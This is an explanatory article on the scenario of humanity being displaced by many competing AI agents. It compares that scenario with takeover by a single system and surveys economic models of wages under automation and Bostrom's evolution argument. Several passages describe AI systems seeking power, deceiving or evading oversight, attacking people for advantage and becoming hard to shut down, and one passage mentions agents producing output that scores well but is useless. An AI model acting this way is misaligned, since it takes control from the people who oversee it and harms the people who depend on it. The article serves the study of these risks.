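# Displacement of humanity by several powerful AI agents

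## What the scenario says and how it differs from takeover by one system

Displacement by several powerful AI agents is a scenario in which many capable non-human agents come into existence and none becomes strong enough to rule the rest. They compete with each other and with people for land, energy, money and political influence, and people lose. People may end up with a small share of a very rich world, or with next to nothing, or they may die out. This could happen even if no single machine conquers anyone and nobody intends it.

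In the usual version of the scenario, a company hands its purchasing, design and investment to AI systems because they are cheaper and faster than its staff. Its competitors do the same or lose their customers. Governments that fear falling behind their rivals automate their offices and armies. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that anyone who refuses to take it will eventually lose out to those who do. By the end, most production, and most decisions about what to produce, no longer involve people.

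### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term owes much to the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the foundation's definition misunderstood it. Because the definition concerns effects, a thousand specialised systems could meet it together, and no machine would have to resemble a human mind. Economists have also taken up the term. The *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, written for the proceedings of a conference in September 2025, attributes the change to human intelligence, now the bottleneck of the economy, becoming something anyone could reproduce in quantity. That matters because intelligence is a large part of what employers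 pay people for.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting over time. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that such a system uses tools and works with little or no human oversight. A program that runs a shop for a month is an agent in this sense, unlike one that answers a single question. An agent need not be conscious.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves want. Two systems may each be perfectly aligned with their owners, and competition between them may still produce a world that neither owner wanted.

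The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) requires that this power be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. Examples would include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine or upload (a human mind copied into software) that had taken control of the world. A singleton can contain any number of people and companies with their own aims, as a liberal state does, but no other agent of equal power. A multipolar outcome is a world with several powerful agents or blocs, none able to rule the others. Such an outcome can be good or bad for people, and today's world of rival states is also multipolar.

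AI systems are the clearest case of non-human agents, but automated companies also count. An automated company is a firm whose software buys, sells and invests, and which would carry on if its staff and shareholders stopped taking part. Today's corporations also outlive their founders and sometimes profit at other people's expense, but they don't count because people still do the work and collect the income. Uploads, which are software copies of human minds, are the hardest to classify. A faithful copy of a woman who remembers her childhood and misses her friends has a fair claim to be human. But an owner can copy and edit software, and in a competitive market owners would profit from any edit that made the upload work harder. Once the edits have gone so far that nobody who knew the woman would recognise her, the upload counts as a non-human agent.

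### Three degrees of displacement

In the mildest degree of displacement, people survive and may even grow richer, but their share of all wealth and influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their account, the share of American national income paid as wages, which has been around 60 per cent for over a century, drifts towards zero while measured growth stays strong, and people live on investments, welfare payments or a basic income. They compare this to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever before, but whose cultures are marginal within the states that surround them.

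Dispossession is worse, because people can no longer secure basic necessities even though the economy around them is enormously productive. People whose incomes are rising can still become destitute if they need goods in fixed supply, such as land. If total income grows a hundredfold while people's income grows tenfold, their share falls from nearly everything to about a tenth. They can buy far more manufactured goods. But if everyone, human or not, keeps spending the same fraction of income on land, its price rises a hundredfold, and people can afford only a tenth as much land as before. Food and housing require land, and most other things require energy, which the machines would also be bidding for. People who already own land gain from the rise in prices, so the outcome depends heavily on who owns property at the start and whether the law continues to protect it.

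Extinction is the most extreme form of displacement, and it needs a separate argument. Kulveit and colleagues reason that human life takes substantial resources, so a permanent loss of influence could plausibly end in everyone's death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that because people live all over the world in very different circumstances, some would adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would survive. The paper also points out that humanity could permanently lose its say over the future while remaining alive and prosperous. Evidence that people's share of influence and resources is shrinking is therefore not enough to predict extinction. That prediction also requires showing that no agent with land and energy to spare would be willing and able to leave people enough to survive.

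### The comparison with single-system takeover

In the more familiar catastrophe scenario, a single AI system takes control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces that scenario to two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any final goal gives a system reason to gather power and resources. An AI that improved itself very quickly, and whose goal did not include human welfare, would then take control because control is useful for achieving its goal.

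| | Displacement by several agents | Single-system takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Many, none able to rule the rest | One system, or copies acting as one |
| Does anyone plan it? | Nobody need plan the overall result | Usually the system does, as a means to its goal |
| Speed | Probably years or decades, possibly months | Usually sudden, after a jump in ability |
| What a warning would look like | Slow changes in who earns, spends and decides | Deception or evasion of oversight, or no sign at all |
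| Would aligning or shutting down one system stop it? | No, others would take its place | Yes, if people managed it in time |

The row on planning needs a qualification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control lapses. Displacement by many agents is passive in the version described by Kulveit and colleagues, but the agents may also actively seek power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), considers many misaligned systems of similar ability that all seek power and compete with people and with one another. Each system in that scenario has a plan, even though none of them planned the overall outcome.

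Speed distinguishes the two scenarios less reliably than the table suggests. Chin pairs sudden catastrophe with a single agent and gradual catastrophe with many, as do the best-known stories, but other combinations are possible. If several developers reached the same breakthrough within weeks of each other, many agents might overtake people in months, while a single system could build up its lead over a decade. A slow process may also end abruptly. Chin's example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost almost a trillion dollars in value and recovered, all in less than half an hour. The trading programs responsible had taken years to spread. The crash is a rather weak precedent for losing control of a civilisation, since the market rebounded and no one lost any autonomy, as Chin acknowledges.

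The gradual scenario assumes at least as much as the sudden one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted AI progress as an assumption that the gradual accounts share. A sudden takeover needs one burst of progress, while slow displacement needs progress to continue through recessions, bans and public anger until machines can do nearly everything that people now do for one another.

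Chin compares a sudden takeover to the Chilean coup of September 1973. Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its vote to 44 per cent only six months before the army overthrew him, so anyone watching the elections would have thought his position was improving. The signs of displacement, by contrast, would be visible. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of national income that goes to AI, separately from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money they spend unsupervised. These numbers would be hard to interpret, because no one knows at what level any of them becomes dangerous and shareholders would welcome a falling wage bill.

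The last row of the table has the largest practical consequences. If the danger is one system, a developer can deal with it by aligning that system or switching it off, but if the danger is competition among several, switching one off only means that its customers move to the others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions. Shutdown also becomes harder as people come to depend on the systems. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that hand over more and more decisions because they fear competitors who hesitate less, and that eventually hardly dare to switch anything off. Chin therefore proposes different remedies for the two dangers. The main hope against a sudden takeover is to halt development before the dangerous system exists.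 Halting development to prevent a gradual loss of control is difficult because nearly everyone wants capable AI, so most of the work has to come after the systems are built, in how societies use them and provide for people whose labour has lost its value.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) considers whether one well-aligned system would be safer than many. More agents do mean more places where coordination can fail, but the paper argues that a single system is a single point of failure, because no rival exists to check it if its alignment is slightly wrong. Bostrom made both points about singletons in 2005, writing that a singleton could call off a ruinous competition but that a bad one would ruin everybody at once. A remedy for displacement can therefore make takeover by one system more likely, and vice versa.

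The two catastrophes may have much the same result for people. Carlsmith draws an analogy with chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or institution rules it. Disagreement among humans does little to help them. Both scenarios require AI systems that surpass people at most of what confers power, and both require humans' loss of power to be very hard to reverse.

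### Borderline cases

Many copies of one model can count as one agent or as several, depending on how they behave when their instructions conflict. Two copies working for rival banks are separate agents if each pursues its own client's interest, but parts of one agent if one gives way for the sake of a goal they share. Bostrom allowed that even separately evolved individuals could form a singleton if they came to hold fundamentally the same values. Unlike other competitors, competing copies would share the same defects, and the developer might be able to fix them all with a single correction. Different models can also come to share traits. Kulveit and colleagues describe the case of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting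 could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company.

Rival AIs that unite against people are also hard to classify. The outcome is multipolar if they divide what they take and go back to competing, but if their agreement binds all of them permanently, they have formed a singleton. An attack may not require an alliance. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might attack people first to gain an edge over the other. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that there will be peace only if the incentive to seize power is negative for every advanced agent, since one agent with something to gain could start a conflict that draws in the rest.

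### The questions in dispute

Whether this scenario should worry people depends on four questions, and most of the arguments since the nineteenth century bear on at least one of them. The first is whether machines can outcompete people at all, or whether there will always be something that only people can do and that others will pay for. The second is whether, if machines can, there would be many winners or one would soon subdue the others. In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. A multipolar world would then be temporary, though it might last long enough to be fatal. The third is whether rivalry among many winners would protect people, as competition between shops protects customers, or would put any agent that spends anything on human welfare at a disadvantage. The fourth is whether the result would be bad if the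 successors were cleverer than human beings and perhaps happier.

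## Machines as economic competitors, from 1863 to the first models of the 1990s

The idea that machines might outcompete people is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a well-known novelist, wrote under a false name to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (Butler, 1863) he treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever, with people's choice of useful designs taking the place of natural selection. He concluded that people, by improving machines every day, were creating their own successors.

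Butler expected machines to domesticate people, as people had domesticated horses and dogs, rather than exterminate them. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build more of them. Butler saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, which he thought was a remote prospect. He nevertheless ended by calling, half in jest, for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, they were already slaves.

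In November 2026 the economists Lo and Zhao put Butler's guess into a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. The model has families of AI systems that share software and hardware, so a single fault can bring down a whole family at once. People then choose which systems to restore. If they favour the ones that have served them well, a helpful family grows more slowly in normal times but recovers better after a crash. Competition favours helpfulness only if people are good at telling helpful systems from selfish ones and the systems are bad at repairing themselves. Once self-repair passes a certain level, competition favours no helpfulness at all, even if people judge perfectly. Dependence still gives people some protection in the model, because AI that cannot restore itself weakens as the human population shrinks and so never drives it to zero. Butler's reasoning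 therefore holds only while machines need people to maintain them.

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin expected machines to outgrow that need. In *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1990) they predicted that artificial organisms would appear within fifty to a hundred years. Computer viruses already met most of their criteria for life. A virus copies itself, stores its own description and runs on its host's energy, but viruses could not yet evolve without a programmer. Farmer and Belin thought people would first redesign artificial organisms for commercial purposes, which would benefit both, and the organisms would later redesign themselves. Each generation could then pass its improvements directly to the next, as people pass on ideas, and evolution would speed up enormously. Economic and political pressure would keep making the organisms more capable until they matched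 people and perhaps began to compete with them.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied similar reasoning to companies. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) argues that if robots run all farming and manufacturing, people can earn a living only by entertaining and serving one another, and robots do not buy such services. Money would flow into the automated companies and not come back, until warehouses were full of goods that nobody could pay for. Dividends would return some of the money to shareholders. For everyone else, Moravec proposed taxing the companies and paying the proceeds out as pensions, with the retirement age falling gradually towards birth. People would use their vote, which he considered one of their very few remaining advantages, to write corporate law into the companies' software. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), his 1998 book described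 corporations that people owned only nominally.

Moravec also described how the arrangement could break down. A region that taxed companies too heavily would drive them away, and high taxes on Earth would push their research divisions into space. If a parent company then failed, its division would have no owner, customers or voters to answer to. In a 1995 prediction archived by Elon University, he called such a division "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and expected it to turn the materials around it into more machines.

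### Hanson's copied workers

Butler and Moravec described machines that were better than people, but they did not work out what would happen to wages. Robin Hanson, who spent nine years in AI research before turning to economics, took up that question in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). The paper assumed that uploads would arrive before engineers understood intelligence well enough to write it from scratch. They would have ordinary human skills and motives, but would affect the labour market because they could multiply so easily.

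Hanson's example is an upload who practises contract law. Someone offers to pay for a second copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard. If contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy, which needs no childhood or law school, can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. Copying continues and wages fall until contract lawyers earn roughly the least that any such upload will accept. Most uploads may refuse to be copied, but a few willing lawyers are enough, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages high. Many human lawyers lose their jobs, even though there are more contract lawyers than ever, because a large fraction of the lawyers are copies of the same upload.

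Uploads could multiply in response to high wages as fast as factories build hardware and investors lend money. Human populations respond more slowly, because a child takes about twenty years to become a worker. Hanson added that lenders would favour uploads who put up with hard lives, so competition would shape uploads' values as well as their wages.

Four years later he turned the argument into equations. He announced the result on a mailing list as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998), and a later version bears the title *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Its simplest form is a standard growth model with one change:

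*Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ*, where *L = H + U*

*Y* is total output, *A* the general level of technology, *K* ordinary capital such as factories, and *M* ordinary computers. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, one per cent more labour yields a quarter of a per cent more output. Labour, *L*, is now the sum of human workers, *H*, and machines that can do the same work, *U*.

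While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers and *U* is zero. The human wage is then αY/H, so it rises with output per person. Ordinary computers raise output and therefore raise wages, which matches experience so far. As the computer price *P* falls, machine workers eventually become worth building. Investors then add them until each earns just enough to repay its cost, which gives

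*wage = (interest rate + yearly rate at which computer prices fall) × P*

The machine must earn enough to cover the interest on its purchase price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. If the interest rate and the rate of price decline stay constant, the machine's wage is proportional to the price of a computer, and people who do the same work get the same wage. If computer prices halve every two years, so do wages, and in this model they can fall below what a human being needs to stay alive.

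Hanson used what he considered conservative numbers (α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, human population growth of 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices that halve every two years). Without machine workers the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles in sixteen years. With them it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles in eighteen months. The number of workers has to grow faster still, because output rises while output per worker falls. It grows by about 80 per cent a year, continuously compounded, so it more than doubles annually.

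One reader of the mailing list objected that the model treated thinking machines as slaves. Hanson replied that it did not. Everyone else's pay is the same whether an owner keeps a machine's wages or the machine is free and repays a loan. Customers' tastes matter more. Some may want a human waiter or nurse because the person is human. If such work keeps a fixed share of output, say a twentieth, human wages rise with the economy, which still doubles every 27 months. Whether people end up destitute or very well paid therefore depends on how much the owners of capital care about being served by people.

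In a more realistic version of the model, with many types of job, machines could go from doing a quarter of them to doing three quarters within four years. Wages may rise for a long time before they drop, so good wages today are no evidence against the model, and it is hard to test. Hanson's only dated forecast came from a separate projection based on historical growth rates. It predicted that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years from around 2025, with a wide margin of error. World output grew by about 3 per cent that year.

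### The cap on wages

The core of the argument fits in one line. An employer who can choose between a person and a machine will not pay the person more than the machine costs:

*human wage per hour ≤ compute needed to replace an hour of work × price of that compute*

Suppose that an AI system needs ten hours on a rented chip to do what a bookkeeper does in one hour, and that the chip rents for $4 an hour. The machine's cost then caps the bookkeeper's wage at $40 an hour, so a bookkeeper who earns $30 is cheaper and keeps the job. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, which tracks five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, the cap would fall to about $3.08 after one year and 24 cents after two. For a person who can survive on $6,000 a year and works 2,000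 hours, the subsistence wage is $3 an hour, and the cap would drop below it just after the first year.

The bookkeeper's numbers are invented, and benchmark questions are easier to automate than a job with clients and missing receipts. Manual work also needs robots, whose prices may not fall as fast as the price of computation. Still, under the formula, the level of the subsistence wage hardly matters once the cap is falling this quickly, since doubling it to $6 would bring the crossing forward by about three months. Barnett (2025) explains in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that earlier automation is a poor guide here because older machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to others, while a machine that can do any task can also do the new ones.

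The cap depends on there being enough machines. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. The world has more than three billion workers. As long as the best agents are scarce, their price depends on what other customers will pay, not on what the agents cost to run, so the cap can stay high.

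### Horses and comparative advantage

Horses are the standard precedent for workers whose labour becomes worth less than their upkeep. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom recalled that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. Carriages and ploughs had made horses more productive for centuries, as computers have done for office workers. Then cars and tractors did the same work for less, and owners sent horses that earned less than their feed and stabling cost to the slaughterhouse. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, lists the conditions under which Bostrom expected human wages to fall in the same way: substitutes are cheap and arrive quickly, regulation is light, and the law protects property well. Wages would then settle near the price of the substitute, and capital would earn almost all income.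 Bostrom acknowledged that the comparison fails in one respect, because people, unlike horses, own capital and could live on it.

The economist and blogger Noah Smith (2024) gives the best-known reply in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He grants that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that people could still have well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than anyone else would. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires a secretary, because time spent typing would take time away from much more valuable deals.

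In Smith's example, a gigaflop of computing power could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor could provide one worth $200. But the same computing power would produce $2,000 of value if used for electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value, so the human doctor sees the patient. Smith thinks this would hold even if AI became cheaper and more plentiful, because a richer society finds more uses for AI and bids up its price.

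The argument depends mostly on that last step, which is doubtful. In Smith's example, a fifth of a gigaflop replaces the human doctor, and it costs $400 because it could earn that much in engineering. Suppose a company can build another gigaflop for $50. Companies will keep building until the best remaining use for one more is worth about $50, and a fifth of a gigaflop will then cost about $10. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but earns only $10 an appointment. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out more generally that comparative advantage implies nothing about the level of wages or the number of jobs. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things. People still keep some for pleasure, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes, but far fewer than before the car.

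Smith accepts much of this. He writes that comparative advantage protects people when something limits the supply of AI without limiting people. Limited computing power does this, but limited energy and land do not, because people need them too. If the owners of AI can turn energy and land into more AI, they may bid up prices until other people cannot afford fuel or food. Smith cites farms that take most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households run short, and cash crops that probably worsened a late nineteenth-century famine in India that killed millions.

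He doubts that energy will be the only bottleneck. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years (Rock's Law), while energy prices have changed little, so something else must be limiting the supply of chips. This is good evidence for the present decade, but weaker evidence about a world in which machines also design and build the factories, because labour and expertise add to the cost of factories. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he presented it as a case for legal limits on the land and energy that data centres may use. High wages would then depend on passing and enforcing such limits.

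### What recent models add

Economists have since studied how wages would change on the way to full automation. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide production into many small tasks, all of them necessary for output. People can do every task, and machines can do some. Automating a few tasks makes the people who do the rest more valuable, but each further step crowds the same workers into fewer tasks. Past a certain threshold, those tasks cannot absorb everyone at the old wage, so some people go back to work that machines already do, and competition with machines then sets everyone's pay. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk by Korinek, describes the outcome as a period of rising wages followed by a sudden collapse, which may come before machines can do everything.

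In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a gentler conclusion from a similar starting point. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and wages approach the value of the compute needed to replace a worker. This is the same wage cap, but in Restrepo's model it stops falling because each additional unit of compute adds as much to output as the one before. Average pay stays above its level before automation, while labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

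Hanson and Restrepo disagree about how much one more computer is worth when there are already a great many. In Hanson's model, computers become ever cheaper to make, but other inputs do not grow fast enough to keep each computer equally useful, so their value falls and wages fall with it. Restrepo's result holds only if the economy can absorb unlimited compute without running short of anything else, which looks optimistic if land and energy are scarce. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall after full automation, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

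Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cap will apply to some work much sooner than to other work. Pay for any task whose results can be measured will fall towards the cost of compute, however prestigious the task. People will still earn money by checking what agents have done and accepting liability for it. This source of income may shrink, though, because companies that automate junior jobs stop training the people who would later do the checking, and senior experts sell their knowledge as training data for their replacements. Companies then have reason to deploy agents that nobody has checked, and those agents use up resources producing output that scores well but is of no use to anyone.

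Forecasts for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the AI developer Anthropic, total output is 32 per cent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower, and wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would. The collapse in the theoretical models comes later, when machines can do the work of the other occupations too.

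### Living on capital

If wages collapse, people can live on what they own. In 1994, Hanson advised people to sell part of their future earnings and buy shares and property, since total wealth would rise even as pay fell. A family that did so could become a "rich but marginalized lineage". In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) likewise expect most people to be far better off after full automation because wages are only one source of income. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the economics is sound for people who have investments.

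Most people own few shares. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the share of income that goes to physical capital, including chips and robots, to rise towards one hundred per cent. They compare types of inequality in the United States using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. As wages disappear, the distribution of income comes to resemble that of capital. They think the remedies most likely to work are giving every citizen a stake in the capital, or taxing capital to pay everyone a basic income that grows with it. Moravec's pensions were an early version of the same idea.

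All of this assumes that people own the machines. Growiec and colleagues also allow for AI systems that keep their earnings, and they point out that for the human population this is no different from foreign ownership. Suppose output is 100, with 90 going to capital and 10 to wages. If people own all the capital, they receive 100. If autonomous AI systems own four fifths of it, people receive 18 from capital and 10 from wages. The other 72 goes to the AI systems, which use it to buy land and energy for their own purposes.

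There would then be two economies drawing on the same resources. People might decide to trade only with one another, at wages they considered fair, but they would still have to outbid the machines for any land and power they did not already own. If people started with 99 per cent of all purchasing power and the machines with 1 per cent, then at Hanson's growth rates of 4.3 per cent a year for the human economy and 45 per cent for the machine economy, the two would be equal after about eleven years. After another eleven, the machines would have 99 per cent. Scarcity would slow the machines' growth well before then, but by making land and energy expensive for people as well. People who invested their savings in the machine economy at the start would keep pace with it, provided that the machines still recognised their shares.

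## Bostrom's evolution argument, 2004, and what could stop the process

Hanson and Moravec described competition that could leave people poor. A decade later, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considered competition that changes the competitors themselves until none of them enjoys anything. He argued that everything people value could gradually disappear even if no war, plague or hostile machine ends civilisation and technology and society keep growing more complex. He did not predict this outcome, but argued that nobody has good grounds for confidence that it won't happen and that, if competition does tend that way, only a singleton could stop it.

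### Why past progress is weak evidence

Life began with simple replicators and went on to produce animals, consciousness and language. In the past few centuries people have also become much richer, healthier and better informed. Bostrom used the term "Panglossian view" for the belief that this record is a good reason to expect evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, to keep producing desirable results.

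One problem with the record of past progress is that only survivors can study it. Suppose that life dies out on 999 of every 1,000 planets before intelligence evolves. Observers then exist only on the remaining planet, and they find an unbroken series of successes in its history. They would find the same thing if life succeeded nearly everywhere, so they can't infer from their own success alone how often life succeeds. This objection is weaker for the progress of recent centuries, because people would be here to notice even if living standards had not risen. Bostrom's other objection still applies to that progress. Even if past progress was inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last.

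Bostrom thought one of those conditions was already unstable. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. Hardly anyone does, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a love of children rather than a desire for descendants, and contraception lets people have sex without having children. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, selection would favour people who want large families for their own sake or who object to birth control. His example was the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes contraception and whose women had nine children on average.

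Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for two centuries, partly because couples have fewer children than they could support and partly because children grow up slowly. Neither limit would necessarily apply to Hanson's uploads, whose numbers Bostrom thought might double within days. A state that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Expanding into space would help only for a while, because even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain territory in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed, and exponential population growth eventually overtakes cubic growth. Without limits on copying, incomes would fall much as Hanson had predicted in 1994.

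Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adds that technology now changes so quickly that a practice that gives one country or company an advantage may be obsolete before it spreads to the rest. This would explain why so many uncompetitive practices survive today. If technology eventually stops improving, the most competitive practices will have time to spread.

### Minds that outsource themselves, and work without enjoyment

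Bostrom's first scenario begins when engineers can separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that is slow at arithmetic rents a module to do its accounts. Later it rents another to write its letters, and finally one that examines its goals and manages its life. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more customers, so the market favours standard parts. Some uploads enjoy doing their own thinking, but they are less efficient, and competition gradually displaces them. The result could be an enormously productive economy of modules in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compared these modules to companies and states, which few people believe have feelings of their own. He objected to this outcome because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth, not because the minds would be made of silicon.

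It is far from certain that minds would split into separate modules in this way. Bostrom conceded that abilities might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, for instance if an arithmetic module had to fit a particular language module and both had to fit whatever made the decisions. Economists have long explained the existence of companies in a similar way, since keeping work in-house is often cheaper than buying every service from outsiders. The scenario also assumes that something could be good at managing a life without being conscious as a result, and nobody knows whether that is true.

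The second scenario does not need this assumption. Its workers remain conscious but do only dull, repetitive work that raises output by a tiny fraction. Love, jokes, music, sport and friendship used to help people survive and have children. If these no longer bring an advantage, agents who give them up have more time to work and can pay for more copies of themselves.

In the essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, the writer Kaj Sotala illustrates this process with a biological experiment. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the procedure. The strands that copied themselves fastest came to outnumber the rest. After 74 generations, a molecule of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220, losing everything the virus needed outside the dish. The experiment shows how fast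 selection can discard what has become useless. It illustrates Bostrom's worry but isn't much evidence for it, because the strands only had to copy themselves, while survival in an economy takes many skills.

Art and play might survive as advertising. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, which is why peahens find it attractive. People may dance, write poetry and give parties partly to display qualities that others can't observe directly, and future agents might need to do the same. Bostrom doubted this, because much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and an upload that copies itself doesn't need a mate. Bankers already trust a borrower's accounts more than an expensive watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most showing off unnecessary. Even if display survived, it might take a form nobody now would want to preserve. For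 example, Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America competed for prestige by publicly destroying vast amounts of their own wealth.

A newer hope is that competition will favour kindness because cooperation is advantageous. In a talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge addressed the broader question of how human values might survive among many competing AIs. In the online discussion of the talk, one reader objected that a sufficiently capable AI can work out when it is useful to cooperate, explore or play without enjoying any of these things, just as a salesman can be charming to a customer he dislikes. The objection is a good one, but competition rewards behaviour, so the feeling behind it would survive if having the feeling were the most efficient way to produce the behaviour. That may well be why people have such feelings, though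 it is unclear whether the same would hold for minds that can calculate much faster.

### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom called agents "eudaemonic" if they are conscious and value activities such as love, play and art for their own sake. Such agents could be outcompeted in two senses. In the absolute sense, their rivals take over their resources until they die out, as usually happens in nature. In the relative sense, they survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers and with growing wealth, but their share of everything shrinks towards zero.

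Very small differences in thrift are enough to cause a relative loss. Suppose that two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 30 per cent a year on it, in an economy that grows much faster than today's. The eudaemonic group spends a tenth of its income on living and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows by 27 per cent a year. The other group reinvests everything and grows by 30 per cent. With continuous growth, the eudaemonic group's share after *t* years is

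*share = 1 / (1 + e^(c × r × t))*

where *c* is the fraction of income it spends and *r* is the rate of return. After a century the exponent is 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3, and the share has fallen from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. After two centuries it is a quarter of one per cent. Meanwhile the group's wealth has grown more than 500 billion times over in the first century alone. (No real economy could grow so fast for so long, but the share depends only on the gap between the two growth rates.) At a return of 3 per cent, the same fall from a half to a twentieth would take a thousand years.

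The result changes if the eudaemonic group spends a fixed amount instead of a fixed fraction. If it keeps its spending at a tenth of its original income, however rich it becomes, its share falls to about 47 per cent and then stops falling. With a fixed fraction, its share keeps falling because its standard of living rises in step with its wealth. A fixed budget may be hard to keep to if competitors are bidding up the price of land and energy.

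Bostrom considered even the relative loss a disaster, because the other agents would consume matter and energy that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Somebody who cares only about a comfortable life for their own family might not mind. In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post, Hanson allows that people may be content with the values and resources they have, provided they accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of future behaviour. But a relative loss can become an absolute one, and Bostrom doubted that agents with a tiny share of the world's wealth could stop the owners of the rest from taking that share.

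Bostrom did not want to eliminate every non-eudaemonic agent. Robots without feelings might increase total wealth so much that eudaemonic agents had more than they would have had alone, even with a smaller share. The dangerous competitors are those that leave eudaemonic agents with less.

### Why markets may not solve the problem

Bostrom gave three reasons why markets might fail to support eudaemonic lives even if people value them. Otherwise, one might expect people to pay for such lives themselves. People who want holidays already save up for them, and few governments see a need to tax investment so that citizens will take more time off.

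The law may not protect property perfectly. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents could seize it in a coup, steal it little by little, or lobby for laws that favour them. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expected the more productive side to gain on balance. Also, most resources in space don't belong to anyone yet.

Open war would not necessarily eliminate the eudaemonic agents. Bostrom thought the two kinds of agent were unlikely to form opposing armies, since each would have reasons to ally with members of the other. If advanced agents could verifiably and permanently commit to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might offer their support in return for a lasting guarantee of safety and end up on the winning side. Seeking security this way would be dangerous and require a lot of resources, and it could work only if no one used a weapon that killed everybody.

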